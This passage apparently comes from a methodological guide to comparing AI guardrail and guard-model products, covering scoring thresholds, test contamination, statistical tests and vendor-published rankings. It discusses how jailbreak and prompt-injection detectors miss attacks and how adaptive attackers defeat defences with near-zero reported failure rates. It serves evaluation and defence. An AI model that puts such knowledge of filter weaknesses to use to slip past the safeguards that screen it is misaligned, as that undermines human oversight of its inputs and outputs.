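Differences in set-up can be even larger when the testers are different people. Google described its ShieldGemma guard models in *ShieldGemma* (2024). Three later papers, each introducing a rival guard model, also give ShieldGemma's results on ToxicChat: IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024), *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The table shows the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 for comparison:

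| Paper | ShieldGemma 2B | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShieldGemma* | 70.4 | 69.4 | not included |
| *Granite Guardian* | 18.1 | 18.1 | 54.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 6.9 | 67.9 | 53.1 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | not included | 69.4 | 53.8 |

The three scores for Llama Guard 3 are within about one point of each other, so the data can't explain much of the spread for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard's default template lists all the harms it checks for, and the model's output starts with "safe" or "unsafe". With ShieldGemma, the tester has to choose which harm to ask about, how to combine the answers for several harms, and where to set the threshold.

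Google asked ShieldGemma about six harms, took the highest of the six probabilities, and reported the "optimal F1", the best score that any threshold gives. Finding that threshold requires the test's correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have in practice, so 69.4 is the most an operator could score on this test with this method. IBM asked ShieldGemma only about "Dangerous Content" and used its yes-or-no answer. Sexual and harassing prompts fall under other ShieldGemma policies, so the model could correctly answer "no" to one and still be marked wrong. IBM asked its own model about harm in general, although it says this set-up allows a direct comparison between the two.

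IBM's figures also suggest that the threshold caused most of the difference in F1. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 ranked the prompts about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.851 and 0.865, yet one had an F1 three times as high as the other.

The Qwen team probably copied its ShieldGemma figure from Google. Qwen's scores for the 9B and 27B versions of ShieldGemma match Google's to the decimal on both ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. If so, Qwen's table mixes best-threshold scores with scores at fixed settings.

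The 6.9 that Liu and colleagues reported is harder to explain. They found a tenfold gap between the 2B and 9B versions on the same prompts, while Google found the 2B version slightly better. Perhaps very few of the 2B version's scores reached the cut-off, as probably happened in Lek and colleagues' test.

Two tests can use the same dataset but score different prompts from it. *ToxicChat* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, splits 10,166 prompts into training and test halves, and scores detectors only on the part of the test half that people labelled. IBM did the same, using 2,853 prompts. It counted a prompt as harmful if the labellers had marked it as toxic or as a jailbreak, which made 362 prompts (13%) harmful. GuardBench uses the whole test half, of which only 7% is harmful. The extra prompts are nearly all harmless, so flagging them mostly adds false alarms, which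 lowers a guard model's precision.

### Turning several labels into two

Most comparisons reduce every verdict to "safe" or "unsafe". The Qwen team reports both ways of converting Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial". Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. These are F1 scores for the 8B version, with the averages of the first two rows worked out from the team's results:

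| Mode | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Better mode for each set | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |

The team's headline average is the 90.0 in the bottom row, according to a note under its table. A rival guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0 in the same table. Qwen3Guard therefore ranks first if it can switch modes between test sets, and second if it has to use either mode throughout. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the right answers, so the single-mode average of 86 is more realistic.

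The choice between strict and loose scoring can also reverse rankings in other people's comparisons. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues described earlier, the 4B version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 69.0 on ToxicChat, below LLaDA-Guard's 77.6. The Qwen team's own strict score was similar, at 69.5, but its loose score was 82.8, which would have ranked above LLaDA-Guard.

Other testers convert the "controversial" label in other ways. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds half the probability of "controversial" to the probability of "unsafe". *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) maps all labels to safe or unsafe and gives the smallest Qwen3Guard an F1 of 74.7 on ToxicChat. That score matches neither of the Qwen team's own results, which are 65.1 in strict mode and 77.7 in loose mode.

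Some tests avoid the conversion. *SafePyramid* (2026) gives a guardrail a whole policy and tests whether it can identify which rules a case breaks. Guard models that can only output yes or no, or only detect a fixed list of harms, can take a separate version that checks one rule at a time. This version is easier, because the model doesn't have to read the full set of rules, but it needs more calls. The two kinds of score measure different things, and ranking them together would favour the models that took the easier test.

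### Lost messages, unreadable verdicts and new versions

Software can also change a guardrail's input without the tester noticing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests guard models on records of agents at work, which contain messages from tools as well as from the user and the model. Llama Guard 4 accepts only alternating user and assistant turns, and stops with an error otherwise. Qwen3Guard drops the tool messages without warning, so a careless tester would score it on attacks it never received.

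For the benchmark, the researchers folded the tool messages into the turns that the models accept. To check whether this had caused the guards' weak results on prompt injections, they rescored 300 records with every message in its own turn. The area under the ROC curve changed by less than 0.02 for both models, so the folding probably didn't cause the weak results. Few comparisons include a check like this, although it needs only a small sample.

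A guard model's score also depends on how the tester counts unreadable answers. The model may refuse to discuss a harmful prompt, or write a paragraph instead of "yes" or "no". Suppose it flags 80 of 100 harmful prompts, passes 10 and gives unreadable answers to 10. Its recall is 80% if the tester counts the unreadable answers as passes, 90% if the tester counts them as flags, and 89% if the tester leaves them out. The tester should treat unreadable answers as the deployed system would, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

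Products also change after a test. Palit and Woods list Lakera Guard's update frequency as daily, so their scores apply to the product as it was on the days they tested it. They recommend repeating the test over time, partly to find out whether hosted products improve by training on the prompts that testers send. Zizzo and colleagues make their results traceable by naming the version of OpenAI's moderation model and the dated preview of Microsoft's service that they used. They also say that they changed the template for an input check based on Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails.

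### Nine products on default settings

One way to treat products equally is to leave them all on their default settings. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consulting firm Wavestone, tested nine products this way. It used a public set of prompts, about a third of them malicious and some deliberately ambiguous.

The products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had F1 scores above 80%. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI flagged every prompt, while LLM Guard flagged none. Because a third of the prompts were malicious, flagging everything gives an F1 score of 50% and flagging nothing gives zero, although neither strategy distinguishes malicious prompts from harmless ones.

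Testing products at their default settings, as Wavestone did, prevents the tester from tuning a favourite and shows what customers get if they change nothing, as many probably do. But each maker sets its defaults by guessing what a typical customer needs, and the guesses differ. In this test, Microsoft's product made no false alarms and Amazon's caught the most malicious prompts, so their defaults struck different balances between avoiding false alarms and catching attacks. The test doesn't show which would catch more malicious prompts if both allowed the same number of false alarms.

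Two products with equal settings can still do different jobs. In BELLS, LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plain harmful requests. If Wavestone's malicious prompts were mostly plain requests, a jailbreak detector would have let them through. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that has an LLM check the prompt, so its results depend on which LLM is used and what instructions it gets. Based on Zizzo and colleagues' figures, their modified NeMo check wrongly blocked about 36% of harmless prompts in one collection and 63% in another.

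A different test can reverse Wavestone's ranking. On *Poly-Guard*'s test items for the EU's AI Act, LLM Guard had an average F1 of 0.51 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had 0.28. But LLM Guard may have scored higher only because it blocked nearly everything. Its F1 was between 0.65 and 0.67 on eight of the first ten rules, and a filter that blocks everything would score 0.67 on a set split evenly between items to block and items to allow.

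Wavestone then attacked the three cloud products with an automated tool, and each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks. Wavestone also tested the Amazon and Google products at different sensitivity levels. Higher levels caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. The lowest level still stopped most attacks and did better than Microsoft's product. An LLM sat behind the filters in this set-up, and Wavestone doesn't report how many attacks would have failed without a filter.

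### Products that outsiders can't test

Unequal access to products limits even a well-designed comparison. Palit and Woods have results for three of the nine proprietary products they found, and companies that expect to do badly have the least reason to offer a trial. The three tested products may therefore be better than the other six. Palit and Woods credit Lakera with giving free access to its product. They think that covering the whole market would take a larger budget or a partner such as MITRE, a non-profit that already evaluates other security products and has the standing to persuade companies to take part.

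Licences and contracts can also get in the way of comparisons. In *Gemma* (2024), a paper on its open models, Google says that "restrictive licensing" prevented it from running evaluations on Meta's LLaMA-2. It also declined to reuse LLaMA-2's published TruthfulQA scores, because Meta had used a judge model to mark the answers and Google had used multiple choice. Google was right to leave the comparison blank, but as a result readers couldn't use the paper to compare the two models on that test.

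That case concerned a licence for a language model. The terms for a hosted guardrail could forbid customers from publishing test results, require the maker's consent, or allow publication only with enough detail for others to repeat the test. Requiring that detail helps readers, but requiring consent lets the maker suppress bad results. Testers should read the terms before they start, keep a dated copy, and tell readers which products they left out because of the terms.

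### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a bank wants to choose between two guardrails to stop its assistant from giving investment advice. Before testing them, it writes down the policy, the settings, and how it will handle errors and unreadable answers. If it made these decisions after seeing the results, it might favour one product without meaning to.

The bank then collects prompts from its own customers and writes others. It keeps them private, because a maker may have trained its product on public ones. Running them through a hosted product reveals them to its maker, so the bank should ask the maker to agree not to keep them or train on them. It should also hold some back for later tests.

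At least two people label each prompt under the bank's policy without seeing either product's results, which may otherwise influence their labels in unclear cases. They settle disagreements before anyone runs the products.

Both products should get the same information, such as the system prompt and the earlier conversation, in the form each product's documentation recommends. This is fairer than sending both an identical block of text. If the bank's engineers spend two days tuning A, they should spend two days tuning B. They should also publish each product's results on default settings, so readers can see how much the tuning helped.

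The bank saves a copy of any software it can download. For a hosted product, it records the version and date, and alternates between testing A and B so that an update or a busy server is less likely to affect only one of them. At the end, it can resend a hundred of the first prompts. If many verdicts differ, the product probably changed during the test or gives inconsistent answers.

Next, the bank sets each product's threshold so that both have the same false-positive rate on harmless prompts that it won't use for the final score. If it has 2,000 of these prompts and wants a rate of 1%, it picks the threshold at which each product blocks 20. The true rates could still be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.5%, so the bank should also report the false-positive rates on the final test.

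Some products can't be tuned like this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests a guard model that reasons before it answers and finds that 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one. When the researchers limited its false-positive rate to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. That limit would make the model look useless, even though it may work well at a rate of, say, 4%. The bank could instead set the adjustable product to 4% and compare the two there, if it can accept that many false alarms.

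The bank should measure speed on the prompts it expects to receive, because prompt length affects speed. Lakera Guard took 0.07 seconds per prompt in Palit and Woods's first run and 0.31 seconds with the system prompt added. The bank should also measure the slowest few per cent of checks separately, since an average can hide long waits. Palit and Woods ran most tools on a cloud service and Vigil on a local machine, so their times for different tools aren't strictly comparable.

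Prices are comparable only when they use the same unit. Wavestone lists Google's product at $0.10 per million tokens, Amazon's at $0.15 per million characters and Microsoft's at $0.38 per million characters. An English token is about four characters, so Google's price is roughly $0.025 per million characters, or about a sixth of Amazon's. Comparing the listed prices without converting them would make it look like two-thirds.

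A single combined score can hide a weakness that matters to a particular buyer. Wang and colleagues averaged five measures, including added delay, memory use and two measures of success against attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard came first, although its weak result on one of the attack measures led the researchers to warn of gaps in what it detects. A bank that has enough memory but cannot accept those gaps would do better to use the separate figures.

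### McNemar's test

Once both products have checked the same harmful prompts, the bank can count how often they agreed. Suppose there are 500 such prompts (the numbers are invented):

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 380 | 40 |
| A misses | 22 | 58 |

A has a recall of 84.0% and B of 80.4%. McNemar's test uses only the 62 prompts on which the two products disagreed. If the products were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of these. The test measures how far the split is from even. With *b* as the number that only A caught and *c* as the number that only B caught:

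χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 324 / 62 ≈ 5.2

If the products were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 5.2 or more about 2% of the time, or 3% with a common correction for small counts. The bank therefore has fairly good evidence that A catches more. The difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points.

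The bank should run the same test on the harmless prompts. If A also blocked significantly more of those, the thresholds weren't really equal, and some of A's advantage may come from blocking more prompts in general.

Like the earlier confidence intervals, McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent, so the bank should count each family of reworded attacks once. It should also allow for the number of pairs it compares. Eight products make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally good, one or two pairs would be expected to pass the 5% test by luck. A simple correction divides 5% by 28, which lowers the limit to about 0.2%, and the result for A and B would no longer pass.

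Results for single categories of harm need particular caution. Waibl and colleagues tested output filters on 100 harmful exchanges per category. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% in one category, with a 95% interval from 33% to 52%, even though they repeated the test five times. With only 100 items, a buyer couldn't choose between two products on that category alone unless their scores differed a great deal.

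Palit and Woods could have used McNemar's test, because every tool in a run saw the same prompts. In the first run, Vigil caught about six more attacks than Lakera Guard. By that test, a lead of six is significant only if the two tools disagreed on fewer than ten attacks. But in one group of about 120 generated attacks, Vigil missed 53% and Lakera Guard missed 22%, so they disagreed on at least 37 attacks in that group alone. Vigil's lead could easily have been luck.

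## When the test set is already known: contamination and adapting attackers

Palit and Woods suspected that some security tools did better on Deepset's older public set because their makers had trained on it. If the training data includes test items or close copies of them, the test is contaminated and the score partly measures memory. A high public score may fail to carry over to new prompts for other reasons too. The guardrail's makers may have trained it on different items from the same source, which share the test's format and style. Or the new prompts may be harder, in which case the public score was accurate for the prompts it covered.

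How much can memory add? If a guardrail has memorised a share *c* of the harmful test prompts and catches a fraction *a* of the others, its measured recall is:

measured recall = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

With a true recall of 80%, memorising 6% of the test adds only about one percentage point. Memorising half of it would add ten.

### Searching for copies

The direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data, which usually only the developer can do. A search for identical text misses paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two general language models, describes a more thorough search. The developers shortlisted suspicious training samples and had an LLM judge decide whether each was a copy, a paraphrase or only similar in style. They removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data they checked. These samples matched 6% of the questions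 in 30 benchmarks, and 22 of the benchmarks had at least one match.

Finding a near-copy of a test item in the training data doesn't prove that it raised the score. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes an agent guardrail, compared each test instruction with its closest match in the training data. At least 99.7% of the instructions had a similarity score below 0.90, where 1 means identical. The paper acknowledges that similarity alone can't show whether overlap helped the model, so it also tested a version trained without the overlapping material. That version's results were not systematically lower. This comparison is better evidence than a similarity score, but it requires retraining the model.

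Sometimes a developer finds a lot of overlap between the training and test data but still can't tell how it affected the score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small guard model for Russian and English that caught all but 4 of 4,417 prompt injections in Russian. The developers' own audit found that at least 27.1% of that test set overlapped the training data. Leaving out the known copies wouldn't change the score much, because even if all four misses were among the remaining 3,220 or so prompts, recall on those would be 99.9%. But copies the audit missed could be inflating that figure.

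As a second check, the model's recall on the same attacks in English was 88%, lower than in Russian. It may have memorised the Russian versions, but the Russian set may also just be easier, since nine of the other 14 guard models in the comparison did better in Russian too, one of them by 16 percentage points. The audit compared texts only within each language, so it could not have found an English test item that the model had learned in Russian.

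An outsider without access to the training data can look for indirect signs of contamination, such as a fall in the score when someone rewords the test prompts without changing their meaning, as happened to the Mistral model in BELLS-O. To check whether new prompts are harder, a tester can try both sets on people, or on an older guardrail finished before either set existed. If these also do worse on the new prompts, difficulty is at least part of the explanation.

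### Young's 57-point gap

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination may make public benchmark scores misleading, and argues that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise.

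But the two groups had very different mixes of harmless and harmful prompts. The public group had 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, while only 10 of the new prompts were harmless. A filter that never blocked anything would have an accuracy of 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a drop of 31.6 points that would look like poor generalisation. A filter that blocked everything would appear to improve by the same amount.

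It is possible to remove most of this effect, because the paper also gives each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts. It doesn't say how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each model passed, so the share of harmful prompts caught can only be given as a range:

| Guard model | Fall in accuracy, as Young reports it | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
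| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's gap is real on these prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's gap disappears because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. Its accuracy was higher on the public set only because it allowed nearly all the harmless prompts there. ShieldGemma 9B's gap may also be close to zero.

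(The calculation assumes 510 harmless prompts in all. Young's table of sources gives that total, but its rows add up to 610, and the sources together come to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The accuracies in the rest of the paper fit 510.)

The reanalysis also undermines Young's suggestion that, because Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B have the smallest gaps, they may be better choices where an operator expects new attacks. A small gap can also mean that a model is equally mediocre on both sets. These two models each got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts as the 5B model and got only 12% of the harmless ones wrong, so it looks like the better choice despite its larger gap.

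Unreadable answers also complicate the comparison. Young reports that the 5B model let through 12.5% of harmful prompts but correctly flagged only 49.9%, so apparently more than a third of its answers to them were neither a pass nor a block. In 11.1% of its responses, the model wrote a chat reply instead of a verdict, sometimes supplying the content it should have flagged. If an operator blocked every unreadable answer, the guardrail would perform very differently from the results in the table.

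### What the new prompts measure

Whether Qwen3Guard failed on the new prompts depends partly on what should count as harmful. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea from a customer who missed a refund deadline because of a death in the family. Young counts a guard model as wrong if it lets such prompts through. Many operators would want the chemicals question answered, and the refund plea is a matter for the shop's refund policy. The close agreement among the people who labelled the new prompts (Cohen's kappa of 0.89) shows only that they shared a standard, and Alibaba may have trained its model to a different one.

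Bad labels probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if a third of the 135 new prompts labeled harmful were acceptable, and Qwen3Guard had allowed all of them, it would have caught between 43% and 54% of the rest, still far below 90%. At least 80 of the labels would have to be wrong for the gap to disappear.

Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", might account for some of it. Young describes software that reads "safe" and "unsafe" from the model's answers but doesn't say how the software treated "controversial", the label that borderline questions are most likely to get.

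By the formula above, contamination alone would explain the gap only if Qwen3Guard had memorised about 85% of the public harmful prompts. This is conceivable, because most of those prompts are jailbreaks that had circulated for years, including a collection from 2022 and 2023, and developers of guard models have good reason to train on such material. But in BELLS-O, the same model caught 94.9% of harmful prompts from a set that was never openly published (with "controversial" counted as harmful), so it can recognise plainly worded harmful prompts that it hasn't seen before.

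The most likely explanation is that the new prompts are a different kind of test. The public ones mostly contain open requests for harm or recognisable jailbreaks. The new ones sound like ordinary questions from students, employees and customers, and Young wrote them to test styles of attack that seemed likely to work. The paper acknowledges that contamination is unproven and that a difference in the kind of prompt, or overfitting to a style, could also be responsible. With only 145 new prompts written for one study, nobody can tell these explanations apart. The study's most useful lesson is that a guard model with an excellent public score can miss most harmful requests that arrive in polite, professional language.

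Young also tried five of the models with seven different prompt templates, the instructions that tell a guard model how to classify a text. All 1,445 prompts went through each combination:

| Guard model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with its own template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 60.2% |
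| Nemotron Safety 8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 60.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 63.2% |

None of the five models did best with its own template. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points depending on the template wording around the prompt, about as much as the gap between its results on public and new harmful prompts. A tester who used a poorly chosen template could easily mistake the resulting drop in accuracy for poor generalisation.

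Young takes Qwen3Guard's stability across templates as a sign that it understands harm rather than relying on patterns, and suggests using such stability as a proxy for generalisation. The study's own results suggest otherwise, because Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five and also had the largest gap. Nine-tenths of the prompts in the template test were public, so a model that recognised them would be stable whether or not it could handle new ones.

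### Testing on data from another source

A better experiment keeps the test set the same and changes the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 items altogether. The classifiers were simple probes that use a language model's internal activity as input. Fomin ran the usual test, which trains a classifier on some prompts from every dataset and tests it on others, and a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains it on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out.

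With the usual method, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996. With whole datasets left out, it was 0.912. In other words, the chance that a random harmless prompt scored higher than a random harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The effect was uneven:

| Dataset | Accuracy when it was part of training | Accuracy when it was left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
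| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Differences in difficulty can't explain most of these falls, because both figures in each row come from the same dataset, although not from exactly the same prompts. Copied prompts are also a less likely cause, since the usual method also tests on prompts held back from training. The classifiers seem to have learned what each dataset looks like. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is enough to classify a prompt correctly, and a separate classifier could identify the source with 96.6% accuracy. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which was larger, at 12.5 points of accuracy, on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the result barely changed, and seven standard remedies also failed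 to close the gap.

The Deepset row is relevant to Palit and Woods's suspicion. Training on Deepset's prompts improved Fomin's classifier by only 2.5 points on that set, though this was measured on just 116 prompts. Other detectors may have gained more, but good results on Deepset don't necessarily come from training on it.

Some makers now label their own results according to whether the training data came from the same source. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained three versions of a guard model called ARBITER, each on a different dataset. They shade the in-domain scores, those on test prompts from the dataset used in training, and leave the out-of-domain ones white. These are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

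| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **87.2** | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | **89.1** | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | **82.3** |

Each version scores highest on the test set that matches its training data (in bold). The WildGuardMix version drops by 21 points between its own test set and ToxicChat. A version trained on ToxicChat scores 82.3 there, so about 14 of the 21 points come from training on different data. The other 7 are the gap between the ToxicChat version's score on ToxicChat and the WildGuardMix version's score on its own test set, perhaps because ToxicChat is harder or because its small share of harmful prompts lowers precision.

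Some of the 14 points reflect labelling policy rather than a failure to recognise harm, because a model trained on ToxicChat also learns what the dataset's labellers counted as harmful. That doesn't help a customer with a different policy, so the out-of-domain figure is usually the better guide to what the customer will see.

Readers can only make this distinction if makers disclose their training data. Islam and colleagues count every result for GuardReasoner as in-domain, because Liu and colleagues trained it on material from all three datasets. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 and tested it on other public sets. They note that the training data of some rival models is not public, so those models may have been trained on data from the sets used in the comparison. That would make LLaDA-Guard's narrow lead in average F1 more impressive,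 but nobody outside the companies that made those models can confirm whether they were.

Oblakov and colleagues could confirm one such case. Among the 15 guard models in their main comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard had the highest score on Aegis 2.0 prompts. Its training data comes partly from Aegis 2.0 and overlaps with the test portion. They left the score in the table with a warning beside it.

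### Attacks change after the test

Even an uncontaminated test set becomes outdated. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), researchers trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and followed it over the next nine, and it got worse as the attacks changed. They explain that developers train their models to resist known jailbreaks, so the ones that still work are increasingly unlike the old ones. The detector's error rates stayed fairly low, but they point out that false positive and false negative rates both have to be extremely small for practical use.

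A maker who tested that detector only on prompts from the first month would have gotten the same score every time, because neither the detector nor the test had changed. For the same reason, a guardrail's score on jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 mainly shows whether it stops attacks its makers have had years to study.

Attackers also adapt to the defence they face, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. As Fomin notes, Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that twelve recent defences, including some with published attack success rates near zero, failed against attackers who adapted to them.

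Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. A fixed test tries each attack once and measures the share that gets through. If that share is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than random tries.

Testers who use adaptive attacks therefore have to report who attacked the system, how much they knew about it, how long they had and how many attempts they made. Anthropic partly does this by counting vulnerabilities per several hundred thousand queries, and the research group FAR.AI goes further by measuring what it costs to break a defence. Such results are harder to compare than percentages, because a skilled team and a careless one can report very different figures for the same product.

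A leave-one-dataset-out test doesn't measure how well a classifier resists attackers who adapt to it. Fomin warns that a classifier can do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar datasets and still fail against someone trying to evade it. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro with a fixed set of text alterations and not with adaptive attacks. Anyone can download the model and practise evading it.

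### Hidden, refreshed and private test sets

The usual remedy for contamination is to restrict access to test items. MLCommons hides half of AILuminate's prompts, and CeSIA shares BELLS-O with researchers only on request. This makes it much harder for a maker to train on the test, by accident or on purpose, but it also means outsiders have to trust the labels.

Young withheld the study's detailed attack prompts to prevent misuse, which is a reasonable precaution. But the few published examples raise doubts about the labels, and readers can't tell how many of the 135 harmful prompts have the same problem. They also can't rerun the test with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as harmful, which would settle one of the main questions about the result.

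Replacing the items regularly deals with ageing as well as contamination, but people have to label every new batch, which *JailbreaksOverTime* warns is expensive at scale. Scores from different editions also stop being comparable. If a guardrail falls from 90% to 80%, it may have got worse or the prompts may have got harder. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping some old items in each new edition and running several guardrails on both the old and new items. If they all drop by ten points on the new items, those items are probably harder, but if one drops by 40 while the others drop by ten, its earlier score is suspect.

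A company can also build a private set for itself and use it only once. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian conversations before they began development and ran the finished model on them a single time. The model caught 91% of the attacks, about what they would have expected from their other tests. Its verdicts on the chatbot's replies were much worse:

| Test set for replies | Harmless replies wrongly flagged |
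|---|---|
| Main Russian set, used during development | 4.3% |
| Aegis 2.0, used during development | 19.3% |
| Reserved set, used once | 56.3% |

The last figure comes from only 71 harmless replies, but its 95% confidence interval starts at 44.8%, so chance can't explain the difference. The replies in the reserved set were mostly role-play, which the researchers think may have confused the model. Here too, the new items differ in kind from the old ones, so the result doesn't show how much the model had overfitted to the development sets. Without the reserved set, though, the company would have published 4.3% and 19.3% and had no warning of the problem.

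The company deserves credit for publishing that result, but it has kept the test items, the training data and most of the evaluation code internal. An outsider can download the model and run it on other prompts, but can't check whether the 71 replies were harmless. Private test sets can also favour the company that wrote them. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third of 35 guard models on an overall score that included three of the company's own sets, and fifth when the researchers left those sets out.

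Testers could release a random sample of a hidden test set with its labels and keep the rest private. If outsiders reviewed 100 items and disputed 10 of the labels, they could estimate that between about 5% and 17% of all the labels were open to dispute. For attacks too dangerous to publish, a few outside reviewers could inspect the sample under a confidentiality agreement.

Before the test, a tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the set is too old to be useful, the tester could release the harmless prompts and any attacks that no longer pose a risk, with a separate fingerprint for each item. Readers could then check that those items and labels were used in the original test, but only after the products had changed.

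## Vendor-run rankings and selective reporting

Many of the guardrail rankings online come from companies that sell one of the ranked products. The company usually chooses the test data, the metric and the settings for rival products, and decides whether to publish the results. Such rankings are therefore weak evidence of how the products perform.

### Who comes first

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* has six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and hallucinations. GuardionAI ranks detectors of prompt attacks in its *Agent Security Benchmark*. White Circle released *CircleGuardBench*, a test of guard models, alongside two guard models of its own. Enkrypt AI's *Ensuring AI Safety and Compliance* (2024) compares four makers' defences against prompt injection. Johnston's *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (2025) covers six detectors, including one made by Johnston's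 employer, Alice. Lakera built the Prompt Injection Test (PINT) and invites other makers to take it.

| Publisher | Rivals include | Test data | Open to outsiders | Publisher's own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Microsoft, Google, Bespoke Labs | Datasets the company selected | Data and code | Apparently first in all six categories |
| GuardionAI, *Agent Security Benchmark* | Microsoft, Google, Amazon | Prompt attacks, source unclear | Unclear | First, with an F1 of 86% (next best 43%) |
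| White Circle, *CircleGuardBench* | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Harmful questions, partly from public sets, and generated jailbreaks | Leaderboard | Ahead of the rivals it names |
| Enkrypt AI | IBM, Microsoft, Amazon | Not identified | No | "The clear leader" |
| Alice, Johnston | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Over 28,000 prompts | Summary and a fuller report | First on F1 and precision |
| Lakera | Any maker that takes part | 3,007 inputs, partly from Lakera's own database | Code and results, but not data | Launch post gives no ranking |

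All five companies that announced a result put their own product first, or ahead of every rival they named. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, a report on DKnownAI Guard, also ranks that product first of four on both recall (96.5%) and the share of harmless items allowed (90.4%). The threshold alone probably can't explain its lead on both measures, but the choice of data or the rivals' settings could.

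These results don't show that anyone cheated. A company whose product comes fourth can choose not to publish the result, so buyers would see one vendor after another ranked first even if every test were honest.

Some makers do publish less flattering rankings. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro placed their own model third of 35. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) reports a test by the firm ML6 on 80,000 Dutch-language prompts, in which Cisco's product came first rather than one from ML6. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ended its study of guardrails by pointing readers to the company's own products.

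The rivals' scores also vary widely depending on who runs the test. Alice's test, reported by Johnston, and GuardionAI's test each give the company's own product an F1 of about 86%. Microsoft scores similarly in the two tests, at 41% and 43%, but Amazon scores 56% in Alice's and 11% in GuardionAI's. Wavestone found an F1 above 80% for Amazon, Microsoft and Google on default settings. The tests used different prompts, and perhaps different features of the same products, so all the figures could be accurate.

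An F1 of 43% is also lower than the score a filter that blocks everything would get on any test set where more than about 27% of the examples are harmful. Raucle's own leaderboard makes this easy to see by including one dummy entry that always blocks and another that always allows.

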